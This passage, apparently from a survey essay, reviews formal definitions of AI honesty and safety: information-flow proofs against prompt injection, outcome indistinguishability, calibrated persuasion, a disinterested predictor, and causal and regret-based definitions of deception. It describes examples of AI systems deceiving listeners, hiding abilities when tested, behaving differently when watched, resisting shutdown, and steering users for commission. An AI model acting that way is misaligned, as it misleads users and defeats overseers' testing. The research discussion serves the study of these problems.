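Conversely, low leakage does not imply a small ε. Suppose a program publishes Alice's true answer one time in a thousand and otherwise publishes nothing. An attacker's chance of guessing right rises only from 0.5 to 0.5005, a leakage of about 0.0014 bits, but the program does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε. Dwork and colleagues rejected this kind of "lottery."

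Min-entropy leakage also depends on what the attacker believed beforehand. If only 1 per cent of respondents have cheated, the best guess is "not a cheat" whatever Alice says, so the leakage is zero. Yet a "yes" raises the probability that she cheated from 1 per cent to almost 3 per cent. *An Alphabet of Leakage Measures* (2022) puts average-case measures and a worst-case form of differential privacy in one family with two adjustable parameters, and concludes that no single measure suits every purpose. An average-case measure seems the wrong choice for a rare but catastrophic act by an AI system.

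One could measure influence on the stop button in the same way, by how well someone could guess what the agent had done from knowing only whether the operator had pressed the button. A limit in bits would allow a little influence, whereas noninterference allows none. But the measure doesn't depend on what a message says, so a truthful warning and a lie that change the operator's decision equally often can count as the same number of bits.

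Ahmadian and Torfah offer a general language for such conditions. Older languages for hyperproperties use the quantifiers "for all runs" and "there is a run". Theirs can also take averages, maxima and minima over runs. An engineer can use it to require that the success rate of an attacker's best password guess, or the largest difference that secrets make to the probabilities of outputs, stay below a threshold.

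Ahmadian and Torfah check these conditions by sampling. For an average, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs needed. Estimating how often a model refuses a given request to within one percentage point, with 99 per cent confidence, takes about 26,500 independent runs. Maxima are harder to estimate because the worst case may never turn up in the sample, so they use extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes. Sampling works on a system whose inner workings are unknown, but it gives a statistical estimate rather than a proof that covers every input.

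### What a proof about a language-model agent covers

Researchers have proved one kind of property for agents built on language models. An agent that reads emails or web pages may obey instructions a stranger has hidden in them, an attack called prompt injection. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents LLMbda, a programming language for agents in which values can carry labels such as "untrusted" or "secret". A value computed from untrusted data is also labelled untrusted. Conversations with the model have labels too, so once an untrusted email enters a conversation, the model's later replies in it also count as untrusted. The program can check the labels before a sensitive action such as sending money.

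Their main theorem is a form of probabilistic noninterference. If two starting situations look the same to an observer who sees only values with certain labels, the probabilities of what that observer sees at the end must also be the same, except for differences caused by runs that never finish. If 2 per cent of runs fail to finish in one situation and 4 per cent in the other, the two distributions can differ by at most 3 percentage points. The theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, and a computer has checked the proof.

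The theorem establishes where untrusted text and secrets can flow, but not whether the model is honest. It treats the model as a probability for each possible reply to each conversation, and it holds whatever those probabilities are, even if the model lies in every reply. If the model reads a trusted document and summarizes it falsely, the summary is still labelled trusted.

Useful agents need permitted channels here as well. LLMbda has a command, "endorse", that relabels untrusted data as trusted. For instance, a program might endorse the category of an incoming email. If there are eight categories, the sender can pass at most three bits through this channel. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement cannot cause secrets to leak, even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted data. But endorsement does weaken the protection against untrusted data influencing trusted results.

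They tested an agent written in LLMbda on a set of simulated banking tasks, using three language models. It resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. They also tried the agent without endorsement on two of the models. The share of tasks it completed when not under attack fell from 75 to 62.5 per cent with one model and from about 65 to 54 per cent with the other.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, objects that somebody has to write a release policy for each task, and proposes comparing the real agent with a reference agent instead. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker who can tell two secrets apart by watching it could also do so by watching the reference agent. An assistant whose job is to send its user's calendar to anyone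 who asks for a meeting therefore passes, because the reference agent would send it too, although the assistant violates noninterference.

Dongol acknowledges two limits of this definition. Controls that block every action make any agent relatively secure, so somebody has to check separately that the agent still does its job. The definition can also pass an agent that leaks a secret. If the reference agent lets the attacker make one guess at a secret number and answers "right" or "wrong", a real agent that sends the attacker the number would pass, because for any two numbers there is a guess that would have distinguished them. Dongol's stricter version requires that the attacker's inputs to the reference agent not depend on the secret.

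For the stop button, the reference might be an agent that does the same work and sends the same reports but has no interest in staying switched on. The definition would then allow useful warnings without a list of permitted channels. But specifying what such an agent would report means deciding much of what corrigibility requires, just as someone had to choose the safe model for copyright.

### Connecting two secure systems

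A proof about one agent may not carry over to several agents that exchange messages. Daryl McCullough found in the 1980s that some forms of noninterference fail when systems are connected. Brackin, Foley and colleagues, including McCullough, use two small machines to explain the problem in their 1996 report *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*.

Machine A sends and receives secret messages, then publicly signals that the count is over and announces whether the total was odd or even. The announcement reveals nothing about the messages A received, because A may have sent an extra one, which would reverse the answer. Machine B does the same, except that it waits for the signal from outside instead of giving it. Each machine is secure on its own in the sense that its public behaviour is compatible with any secret inputs.

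The two machines can be connected so that each receives the secret messages the other sends and B takes its signal from A. If no secret message arrives from outside, both machines count the same messages and make the same announcement. So if one announces "odd" and the other "even", anyone listening knows that at least one secret message came from outside. The leak is small, but Brackin and colleagues note that slightly leaky systems can combine into a very leaky one.

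McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, proposed a stronger condition, restrictiveness, and proved that connecting restrictive systems always gives a restrictive system. Restrictiveness applies to a machine's internal state as well as its outputs. If two states differ only in secret information, equivalent inputs must lead to states that again differ only in secret information, and any public output possible from one state must be possible from the other. Machine B fails this test because a secret message that arrives just before the signal changes what B will output, and B has no time to send another message to mask the change.

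For the deterministic machines that Goguen and Meseguer considered, restrictiveness and noninterference are the same condition, so the problem with composition arises only in nondeterministic systems. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference also survives composition when there is no feedback, meaning that no system's output returns to it. AI agents that hold a conversation have constant feedback. To prove them restrictive, somebody would have to decide which of an agent's internal states count as alike, and a language-model agent's state includes everything in the conversation so far.

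## Can honest prediction mean that no test tells predictions from reality?

Noninterference and related definitions compare a system's behaviour in one situation with its behaviour in another. Honesty also depends on how a system's statements relate to the world, so a definition might compare the statements with the facts. This is harder when the statements are probabilities. If an app gives a flight a 30 per cent chance of leaving late and the flight leaves late, the forecast may still have been good. That flight leaves only once, so nobody can count how often it would have been late.

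*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by treating the forecasts as a simulation of the world. One record lists real flights and whether each was late. A second record lists the same flights, but marks each as late or on time at random, using the app's probability that it would be late. The forecasts are outcome indistinguishable if no test in a chosen class can tell the two records apart.

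Such a test is called a distinguisher. It looks at a flight i and an outcome o (1 for late, 0 for on time) and answers 1 or 0. A predictor meets the definition with error ε if, for every distinguisher A in the class,

|Pr[A(i, o*) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ) = 1]| ≤ ε,

where o* is the real outcome and õ the simulated one. The probabilities cover the random choice of a flight as well as the outcome. An answer of 1 is neither a pass nor a fail. It only has to come up about equally often in both records.

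Dwork and colleagues show that a more obvious definition, which would compare the forecasts with the true probabilities, is too strict. If the true probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, passing a single simple test would require the predictor to match them almost exactly, which is often impossible. Dalenius's first idea of privacy failed for a similar reason, and in both cases the workable definition is weaker.

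### Calibrated but uninformative

Suppose half of all flights leave in the morning and half in the evening, and 20 per cent of morning flights and 80 per cent of evening flights are late. The app gives every flight a 50 per cent chance of being late. Half of them are late, so the app is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the real frequencies.

A test could return 1 when a flight leaves in the morning and is late. In reality this happens for 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 per cent of flights, but in the simulation for 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent. The app therefore fails for any ε below 0.15.

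A predictor is multiaccurate if, for every group on a chosen list, its average prediction is close to the group's real rate. Multicalibration is stricter. Among the members of each group who receive the same prediction, the real rate must be close to that prediction.

To see the difference, suppose every flight has a 50 per cent chance of being late, but the app gives a random half of them a 100 per cent chance and the rest a 0 per cent chance. Its average forecast is about right in every large group, so it is multiaccurate for any reasonably simple list of such groups. But only half of the flights with a 100 per cent forecast are late. A test that uses the forecasts can detect this by outputting 1 when the forecast is 100 per cent and the flight is late. It outputs 1 for 50 per cent of flights in the simulation and 25 per cent in reality.

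Dwork and colleagues define four levels of the condition, according to what the tests can use.

| Level | What a test can use | Matching condition |
|---|---|---|
| No access | The flight and the outcome | Multiaccuracy |
| Sample access | Also the forecast for that flight | Multicalibration |
| Oracle access | Also the forecasts for any other flights it asks about | Stricter than multicalibration |
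| Code access | Also the predictor's program | The strictest of the four |

A match means that each condition can enforce the other, given closely related lists of tests and groups and some loss of precision.

The upper levels can require much larger predictors. At the first two levels, the predictor needs to be larger than the tests only by a factor of about 1/ε². With oracle access, the size of the known construction grows exponentially in 1/ε², and with code access it can grow doubly exponentially. Dwork and colleagues show that some exponential growth is unavoidable with oracle access if a standard conjecture about the difficulty of counting patterns in networks is true. A test that takes little computation can use the predictor's answers to easier problems to check its answers to harder ones, so passing such tests can require a predictor that takes a lot of computation. Dwork and colleagues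 conclude that auditors of the risk scores used in courts should be able to query the algorithm, because seeing only its past predictions limits them to weaker tests. Auditors of other AI systems have the same reason to ask for query access.

### Repairing the forecasts

A short algorithm produces such predictors. It starts by predicting 50 per cent for everything and looks for a test whose two probabilities differ by more than ε. Let Δ be the real probability minus the simulated one. For each flight i, the algorithm computes how the test's answer depends on the outcome, δ(i) = A(i, 1) − A(i, 0), and adds (Δ/2) · δ(i) to the forecast, keeping it between 0 and 1. Then it looks for another such test.

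In the example, Δ is −0.15, and δ is 1 for morning flights and 0 for evening flights. The first repair lowers the morning forecast from 50 to 42.5 per cent, and the second to about 36.9. Each repair removes a quarter of the remaining error. At ε = 0.01, the morning forecast passes the test after ten repairs, when it is about 21.7 per cent. A similar test for late evening flights raises their forecast to about 78.3 per cent.

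The process always ends, because each repair lowers the mean squared distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities by at least 3ε²/4. That distance starts at no more than 1, so there can be at most 4/(3ε²) repairs, however complicated reality is. Running the algorithm requires enough records to estimate how often each test outputs 1, but it doesn't require knowing the true probabilities.

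### One forecast for many purposes

Suppose a late flight costs an uninsured traveller €100. Ida can buy insurance for €30 and Omar can buy it for €10. Ida should buy it when the chance of a late flight is above 30 per cent, and Omar when it is above 10 per cent. A loss function is a formula for what a decision costs, given the outcome, and engineers usually train a new model for each loss function.

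An omnipredictor is a single predictor that can be used with many loss functions. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2023) defines it relative to a collection of losses and a class of rival decision rules. Each user chooses the action that would minimize their expected loss if the forecasts were true. For every loss in the collection, the resulting average loss must be at most ε higher than that of the best rival rule.

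The app that always says 50 per cent isn't an omnipredictor. Its forecasts would lead Ida to insure every flight, at €30 each. If she insured only evening flights, her average cost would be 0.5 × €20 + 0.5 × €30 = €25. Forecasts of 20 and 80 per cent lead her to insure only those flights. They also lead Omar to insure every flight for €10, which is less than the €15 he would pay on average if he insured only evening flights.

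Outcome indistinguishability explains why one set of forecasts can do this. In the simulated world the forecasts are true by construction, so no rule can beat acting on them. For each loss and rival rule, Gopalan and colleagues construct a test that measures how much greater the loss is under the rule than under acting on the forecasts. When the app says 50 per cent for everything, the forecasts favour always insuring. Insuring only evening flights costs Ida €40 in the simulation, €10 more than always insuring, but in reality it costs her €5 less than always insuring, so this test distinguishes the two worlds. If no such test can distinguish them, acting on the forecasts must be nearly as good in reality as in the simulation.

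Gopalan and colleagues prove that ordinary calibration plus multiaccuracy is enough for this for a family of losses that includes those of linear and logistic regression. This combination takes much less data and computation than full multicalibration.

Omniprediction is an attractive result for a definition of honesty because the forecaster doesn't have to know what its users want, and people with different aims can all rely on the same answer.

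### Lies that pass

Differential privacy protects every individual, including the billionaire, but outcome indistinguishability limits only an average over one population. An app that gives the true probability for 99 flights in 100 and lies about the other one passes every test at ε = 0.01, even if the tests can read its code, because the lie affects only 1 per cent of the record. The definition of privacy uses a ratio to exclude this kind of "lottery". Multicalibration protects small groups better because it measures the error within each group, but only if the group is on the list. It also needs much stricter tests. To keep the average forecast within 5 percentage points of the real rate in a group that makes up 1 per cent of flights, ε must be 0.0005.

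The guarantee also depends on which tests are in the class. Suppose an unbreakable code hidden in each flight number determines whether the flight will be late, and half of all flights will be. Giving every flight a 50 per cent chance of being late then passes every efficient test, although the true probability is always 0 or 1. Dwork and colleagues regard such a forecast as the best that an observer with limited computing power can do, and it is surely honest when it comes from that observer.

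But if the app had the key to the code, it could work out which flights will be late, still say 50 per cent, and pass the same tests. The definition does not represent what the forecaster believes, so it treats ignorance and concealment alike. For the same reason, the definition would not distinguish the car seller who hides a slipping gearbox from the one who never noticed it.

If the testers obtain more information, such as the crew rosters, forecasts that used to pass may start to fail, and the repair algorithm can continue from where it stopped. But testers can't check a forecast against information that only the forecaster has.

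### Forecasts that change the outcome

All this assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Many forecasts do, and computer scientists call this performative prediction. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) gives the example of early warning systems in US schools, which estimate each student's chance of graduating so that the school can help those at risk. If the help works, the students graduate and the warnings look wrong.

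A forecast can also make itself true. Suppose a student is told that her chance of graduating is 5 per cent, so she gives up, and her chance becomes 5 per cent. If she is told 70 per cent, she keeps working and has a 70 per cent chance. Either forecast would give her actual chance of graduating. A system trained only for accuracy would tell her 5 per cent, because her failure would be easier to predict. The expected squared error is about 0.05 for that forecast and 0.21 for the other.

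Kim and Perdomo use a predictor that gives a separate probability of the outcome for each possible announcement or decision. It satisfies performative outcome indistinguishability if tests based on the person, the decision and the outcome can't distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones, whichever rule in a chosen class makes the decisions. For the student, it would report that announcing 5 per cent leads to a probability of 5 per cent, and announcing 70 per cent leads to 70 per cent. The school can then choose between them based on its goals. Kim and Perdomo prove that a single predictor can guide decisions under losses with opposite aims, such as accuracy and graduation, and that its size need not depend on how complicated reality is.

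The result has conditions that would be hard to meet for a chatbot. The training data must come from decisions assigned at random, which here would mean telling some randomly chosen students that they will probably fail. The predictor's size and the data it needs also grow with the number of possible decisions, which is manageable for a few risk labels but not for the enormous number of answers a chatbot can give. The result also assumes that predictions can affect people's outcomes but not their recorded characteristics, so it doesn't cover applicants who change their behaviour to get a better score.

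### Steering with calibrated forecasts

A forecaster can also influence decisions without changing any outcome. Suppose the travel app earns a commission on insurance. If it forecasts 50 per cent for every flight, Ida insures all her flights instead of half of them. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the app's commission doubles and Ida pays €5 more per flight on average.

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies a forecaster who has to keep passing a calibration test. In the long run, the test keeps forecasts right on average but allows them to be less informative than the truth. If the penalty for failing is high enough, the forecaster's best strategy almost always passes. So heavier penalties can enforce calibration, but forecasters can still be vague when that benefits them.

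Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, ask how much more a forecaster can gain if the rules tolerate a small calibration error. With no error allowed, their problem becomes Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of influencing people by choosing what to reveal. Suppose Ida's insurance costs €60, so she buys it only when the forecast is at least 60 per cent. An app that reveals all its information sells insurance on half the flights, the evening ones. It can sell insurance on 75 per cent of flights while staying calibrated if it forecasts 60 per cent for all evening flights and half of the morning flights, since 60 per cent of those flights really are late. If the rules allow an average calibration error of 2 percentage points, it can add a few more morning flights and reach 80 per cent.

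Feng and Tang prove that when a forecaster's payoff depends only on the forecasts it gives, its best strategy is to forecast too high at the top of the range, too low at the bottom and with exact calibration in between. They also give efficient algorithms for finding this strategy. Ordinary neural networks often show the same pattern of errors, so an auditor who finds it can't conclude that anyone meant to steer.

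Multicalibration would expose the insurance-selling app if the testers checked morning and evening flights separately. The app could respond by ignoring a difference the testers can't see, such as whether the crew is short-staffed.

### A predictor with no stake in the answer

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines honesty by comparing the predictor with an ideal reasoner, rather than by tests. The ideal reasoner starts with a prior (a probability for each hypothesis before seeing any data) and updates it on a fixed dataset by Bayes' rule, which gives the Bayesian posterior. A predictor is honest if it approximates this posterior and its answers don't depend on which outcomes would be useful to bring about. An honest predictor can still be wrong, because the data may be misleading or the computation too hard.

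The posterior serves as the stand-in for belief that outcome indistinguishability lacks. If the app's data include the crew rosters and imply an 80 per cent chance of lateness, saying 50 per cent departs from the posterior, even if no tester ever sees the rosters. The definition also covers questions whose answers nobody will observe, such as what someone intended. But nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a realistic model of the world, so nobody can directly measure a predictor's distance from it. Even if they could, the distance alone wouldn't show whether a wrong answer was a mistake or a lie. The requirements on training are meant to make lies unlikely.

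The first requirement is that the data separate facts from claims. A measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement may count as a fact. Nearly everything else is recorded as something somebody claimed. For example, "The Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward" is a true record of a false claim. The predictor must also estimate whether each claim is true, treating its truth as one possible explanation of why somebody made it. The aim is for the predictor to answer with what is true instead of imitating what people say.

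Next, the training objective must reach its minimum only at the posterior. Training also must not reward, rank or select predictors for the effects of their answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired. This rules out training on users' approval, and even choosing between saved versions of a predictor by how well they performed after release.

The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. A separate guardrail uses these forecasts to withhold any answer that would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. A surrounding program similarly handles self-fulfilling forecasts. In the student example, 5 and 70 per cent would each be correct once announced. The predictor has no preference between them, and the program chooses by explicit rules that people can audit. As in Kim and Perdomo's approach, somebody has to decide openly which outcome is better.

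Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version of the ban on consequences. It requires training to proceed in the same way if two futures that the prior treats as interchangeable are swapped. In their example, a number moves left or right one step at a time, and a forecast of the next step shifts the odds. If left and right are interchangeable, a predictor that respects the symmetry can't keep pulling the number towards +5 from both sides, but it could still pull it towards 0, which is its own mirror image. They prove that the posterior has this kind of symmetry but concede that the requirement on training is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

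### What the safety theorem proves

The main theorem concerns dangerous predictors. These are predictors whose answers, after the guardrail has done its work, raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a set amount compared with never answering. At every stage of training,

Pr[the predictor is dangerous] ≤ C · R.

Randomly initialized predictors can be grouped into bands with similar training scores. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

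The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes that a finite C exists. It doesn't show that C or R is small, and Bengio and colleagues argue for that less formally. C should be small because nothing in training points towards the harm, and R should be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation for each of 100 users to allow serious harm. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

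They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, though, the argument is much less reassuring, because a predictor that consistently underrates the danger of flattery could make all 10,000 errors through a single fault. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the training score hardly penalizes the kind of error that causes harm. Experiments that found many dangerous predictors could refute the claim that R is small, but experiments couldn't prove it. The theorem also covers only a single predictor, and a network might still hold knowledge that its answers never reveal.

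Much also depends on the prior. Bengio and colleagues want it to be broad and neutral, for example by favouring hypotheses with short descriptions (though what counts as short depends on the language used to write them). It must give some probability to every causal model under consideration, and at least one of those models must be correct. Bengio and colleagues also assume that nobody has selected the data to steer people. They measure even a predictor's danger by the posterior's own estimate of harm, so hazards missing from that estimate aren't counted.

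Suppose someone designed a prior whose posterior led people towards a harmful outcome once deployed. A predictor that matched this posterior perfectly would still be honest by the definition. Bengio and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it outside their argument. Someone therefore has to vouch for the prior, just as someone has to vouch for the fairness metric.

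## Can deception be defined by its causes and its effect on the listener?

Outcome indistinguishability leaves out what the speaker believes and wants, but a common philosophical definition of deception includes both. Under this definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. Francis Rhys Ward, Tom Everitt, Francesca Toni and Francesco Belardinelli formalized this in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) using structural causal games, which extend causal influence diagrams to several decision-makers with separate payoffs.

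Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, state the definition as follows. A speaker deceives a listener about a proposition φ if:

1. the speaker intentionally causes the listener's decision,
2. the listener believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. the speaker does not believe φ.

The definition covers misleading truths and omissions as well as lies, as *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) points out. It lets a tester infer belief and intention from behaviour, without access to a model's internal workings.

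### A weak defender poses as strong

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the defender knows which. It either stands its ground or retreats. An attacker sees this choice and decides whether to attack. The attacker gets 1 point for attacking a weak defender or for leaving a strong one alone. The defender gets 2 points if it is not attacked. It also gets 1 point for standing its ground when strong or retreating when weak.

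Suppose the attacker attacks only defenders that retreat. An honest defender, which retreats when weak, gets 3 points when strong and 1 when weak, an average of 2.8. A defender that always stands its ground gets 3 and 2, an average of 2.9, so a weak defender does better by posing as strong. The attacker can't do better by changing its strategy either, because nine in ten of the defenders that stand their ground are strong.

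In these games, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition is false. When a weak defender stands its ground, the attacker holds back. The attacker would also have held back if it had seen that the defender was strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that the defender was weak, so it falsely believes that the defender is strong. An attacker that never attacked anyone would have no belief about the defender's strength, because it would act the same way whatever it observed.

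The test for intention is whether the defender would still pose if it were certain to get what it wanted. If the attacker is sure to hold back, a weak defender can retreat and get 3 points, so honesty brings an average of 3, compared with 2.9 for posing. The defender no longer has a reason to pose, which means it posed to prevent the attack.

The defender meets the third condition only because having no belief counts as not believing. It has seen that it is weak, but it stands its ground whatever it sees, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about its own strength.

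This has an odd consequence for a car seller who tells every buyer that the gearbox is perfect. Suppose he sincerely believes this about one car but is wrong. He would have said the same if he had noticed the gearbox slipping, so by this test he does not believe the gearbox is perfect, and he counts as deceiving the buyer. Adding other decisions to the model, such as whether he would take the car on a long trip himself, could reveal his belief, but somebody would have to choose which decisions to include.

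### Reasons and side effects

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the full definition of intention. It compares an agent's policy with a set of reference policies the agent could have followed instead. The agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some reference policy at least as good for the agent as its own. If several outcomes together gave the agent its reason for choosing its policy, the definition considers them as a set and excludes any that aren't needed.

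In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Means to an end also count as intended, so a robot that resists being switched off in order to fetch coffee intends to stay on. Ward and colleagues prove that the diagram allows an agent to intend an outcome exactly when it allows an instrumental control incentive on that outcome, which is when the outcome lies on a path from the agent's decision to its reward.

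A definition of deception should exclude false beliefs that are only side effects of a statement. Almost any informative statement leaves someone with a false belief about something, and a very capable system could foresee many of these beliefs. If foreseeing them were enough to make a statement deceptive, nearly everything the system said would be deceptive.

However, the 2023 definition requires the speaker to intend the listener's decision, and does not require the speaker to cause the false belief. Suppose a buyer wants a car only because she has heard a false rumour that it once belonged to a film star. The seller, who hasn't heard the rumour, offers a discount to close the sale, and she buys the car. He intended her decision, and she has a false belief that he does not share. All three conditions hold, although few people would say that he deceived her.

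### Testing a language model's intentions

A tester can look for a system's intentions by fixing an outcome and seeing whether the system changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with their main definition of intention if the system responds optimally to every such intervention and switches policy only when it gains from doing so.

In a trial of the test on GPT-4, a user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This change suggests that GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user medical help.

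In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have alerted the model to what it was translating, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence did more than establish that the user would know how to make C-4 whatever the model did. This problem is hard to avoid with a language model, because the tester fixes an outcome by adding text to the prompt.

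The tests also assume that the system is an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. By this definition, a trained policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, although the policy together with its training process is. Ward and colleagues reply that GPT-4 adapts to changes in its prompt well enough to count approximately as an agent.

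According to the survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), Ward and others also fine-tuned language models to answer falsely on one topic, such as fruit, and truthfully on everything else. Larger models gave more consistent answers when the questions were reworded, which makes it more reasonable to credit them with beliefs. They also produced more falsehoods confined to the chosen topic.

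### Training a speaker to be honest

Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to train speakers in two small games. Their method, called shielding, starts with a policy known to be safe. Whenever training finds a better policy, a program checks it for deception in every possible situation. If the new policy passes, it replaces the old one. They compared shielding with path-specific objectives, a method that trains the speaker as if it could not influence the listener.

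Both methods found the best honest policy in the war game. In the second game, the speaker knows which of three numbers is correct, and the listener bets on one. The speaker usually gains when the listener bets correctly, but one time in ten it gains more if the listener picks a particular wrong number. Without any safeguard, the speaker learned to mislead the listener in those cases. The listener still did best by following the speaker's signals, which were right nine times in ten.

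Shielding again found the best honest policy. But the speaker that was trained as if it had no influence on the listener learned nothing, because influencing them was its only way to gain.

The shield gives a worst-case guarantee like differential privacy's, because it rejects a policy that deceives in even one situation. But the guarantee holds only within the model, and checking every situation may be impossible outside toy games. Sahbane and colleagues also assumed a single-round game and a fixed listener policy. Each check covers only one proposition, so a speaker that passes could still deceive the listener about something else.

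The result also depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy had been a defender that always stands its ground, the shield would have compared one posing defender with another, detected no intention to deceive, and approved the policy it was checking.

Standard causal games also assume that all players know what game they are playing. The attacker in the war game knows that weak defenders pose as strong, whereas fraud victims usually don't know they are being deceived. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends these games to players with different beliefs about the game and about each other. In the paper's example, an AI system hides its abilities because it thinks it is being tested for dangerous capabilities. The human can already see those abilities and is actually testing its honesty. The extension can represent this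 situation but does not include a new definition of deception.

### Deception without intent

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) avoids the question of intention by adapting a definition that biologists apply to animal signals. Under this definition, an AI system deceives a person if the person responds to its signal in a way that benefits the system and that would be appropriate if the signal meant something that is in fact false. Withholding a signal also counts.

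Here "benefit" can mean a higher reward or a lower training loss, both of which developers can measure. A false statement that brings the system no benefit is an error, not deception. Kenton and colleagues make this distinction because developers can change what benefits a system, whereas errors have too many causes to eliminate. White lies count as deception even if they help the listener.

Later work often takes the same approach. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) sets intention aside and focuses on whether a system's signals cause false beliefs and actions that benefit the system. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) uses a working definition that assumes nothing about what a model believes.

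But because the definition leaves out belief and intention, it can't distinguish deception from a mistake that happens to benefit the speaker. The seller who never noticed the slipping gearbox still gains from the sale, so he counts as deceptive. So does a chatbot that repeats a common myth and earns a good rating for it. This may not matter to a developer who wants to remove rewards for false statements, but it makes the definition a poor one for dishonesty.

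### Measuring the effect on the listener

The definitions so far give only a yes or a no. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, propose a number, the listener's regret:

regret = (reward from acting on prior beliefs) − (reward after hearing the speaker).

The speaker is deceptive if the regret is positive. The reward can measure how well things turn out for the listener, how accurate the listener's beliefs are, or both. The definition takes account of what the listener believed beforehand. If a buyer expects an hour's commute and the seller says it takes 30 minutes when it takes 32, the statement is false but brings the buyer closer to the truth.

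Fifty people rated simulated conversations for deceptiveness. A combination of the two kinds of regret correlated with their ratings at 0.70 for conversations about buying a house, 0.48 for small talk between colleagues and 0.37 for nutrition advice. Accuracy of belief mattered more than outcomes in all three settings.

The regret and causal definitions classify the war game differently. Before seeing anything, the attacker thinks the defender is strong with probability 0.9 and would hold back. If it knows that weak defenders pose as strong, seeing the defender stand its ground changes neither its belief nor its choice. The regret is zero, so the defender isn't deceptive under that definition. The causal definition compares posing with an honest policy, under which the attacker would have attacked the weak defender, so posing counts as deception. The definitions also differ when a seller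 lies to confirm a buyer's mistaken belief. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) uses another baseline, the choice of a more sophisticated listener who can see through the deception. For a lie that confirms a mistake, an honest speaker seems the better baseline, but that requires deciding what an honest speaker would have said.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, apply a related measure to language models. They list facts about, say, a house, and have a language model estimate how probable the listener thinks each one is. Their score, belief misalignment, is

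(distance from the truth after the conversation − distance before it) / number of the speaker's turns,

where the distance is the sum of the errors over all the facts. Across 60 conversations it had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings of deceptiveness, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements.

They then trained a model to lower this score when selling a house. The trained model scored 0.11, which is 77.6 per cent lower than the 0.49 scored by a standard instruction-tuned model. Its average task reward was also lower, at 0.40 instead of 0.53. A simpler method, fine-tuning on filtered conversations, scored 0.25 with a reward of 0.52.

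Because the score adds up errors, a speaker can offset a lie with unrelated truths. Suppose a house buyer gives each of five claims a 50 per cent chance of being true. The seller tells the truth about four and lies about the roof, and the buyer believes all five answers. The total error falls from 2.5 to 1, so the conversation counts as informative even if the roof is about to collapse.

The score can also penalise honesty about uncertain facts. Suppose 40 per cent of certain flights leave late and a traveller thinks the chance is 20 per cent. Her average error is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. If an app tells her the correct figure and she believes it, her average error rises to 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. A speaker trained on this score would score best by saying that the flight will certainly be on time. Squaring the errors would fix this, because learning the correct figure would then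 lower her average from 0.28 to 0.24. The problem doesn't arise in the conversations that Abdulhai and colleagues studied, where the speaker knows the facts, but it would for a chatbot that is often unsure of the answer.

### Hiding a goal from an observer

Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, considers systems that hide their goals. In one example, an AI gardener plants native flowers when its owner visits and replaces them with low-maintenance grass when she leaves. Let A be the system's goal, B its behaviour and O whether anyone is watching (1 for yes, 0 for no). The system is deceptive if

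I(A; B | O = 1) ≪ I(A; B | O = 0),

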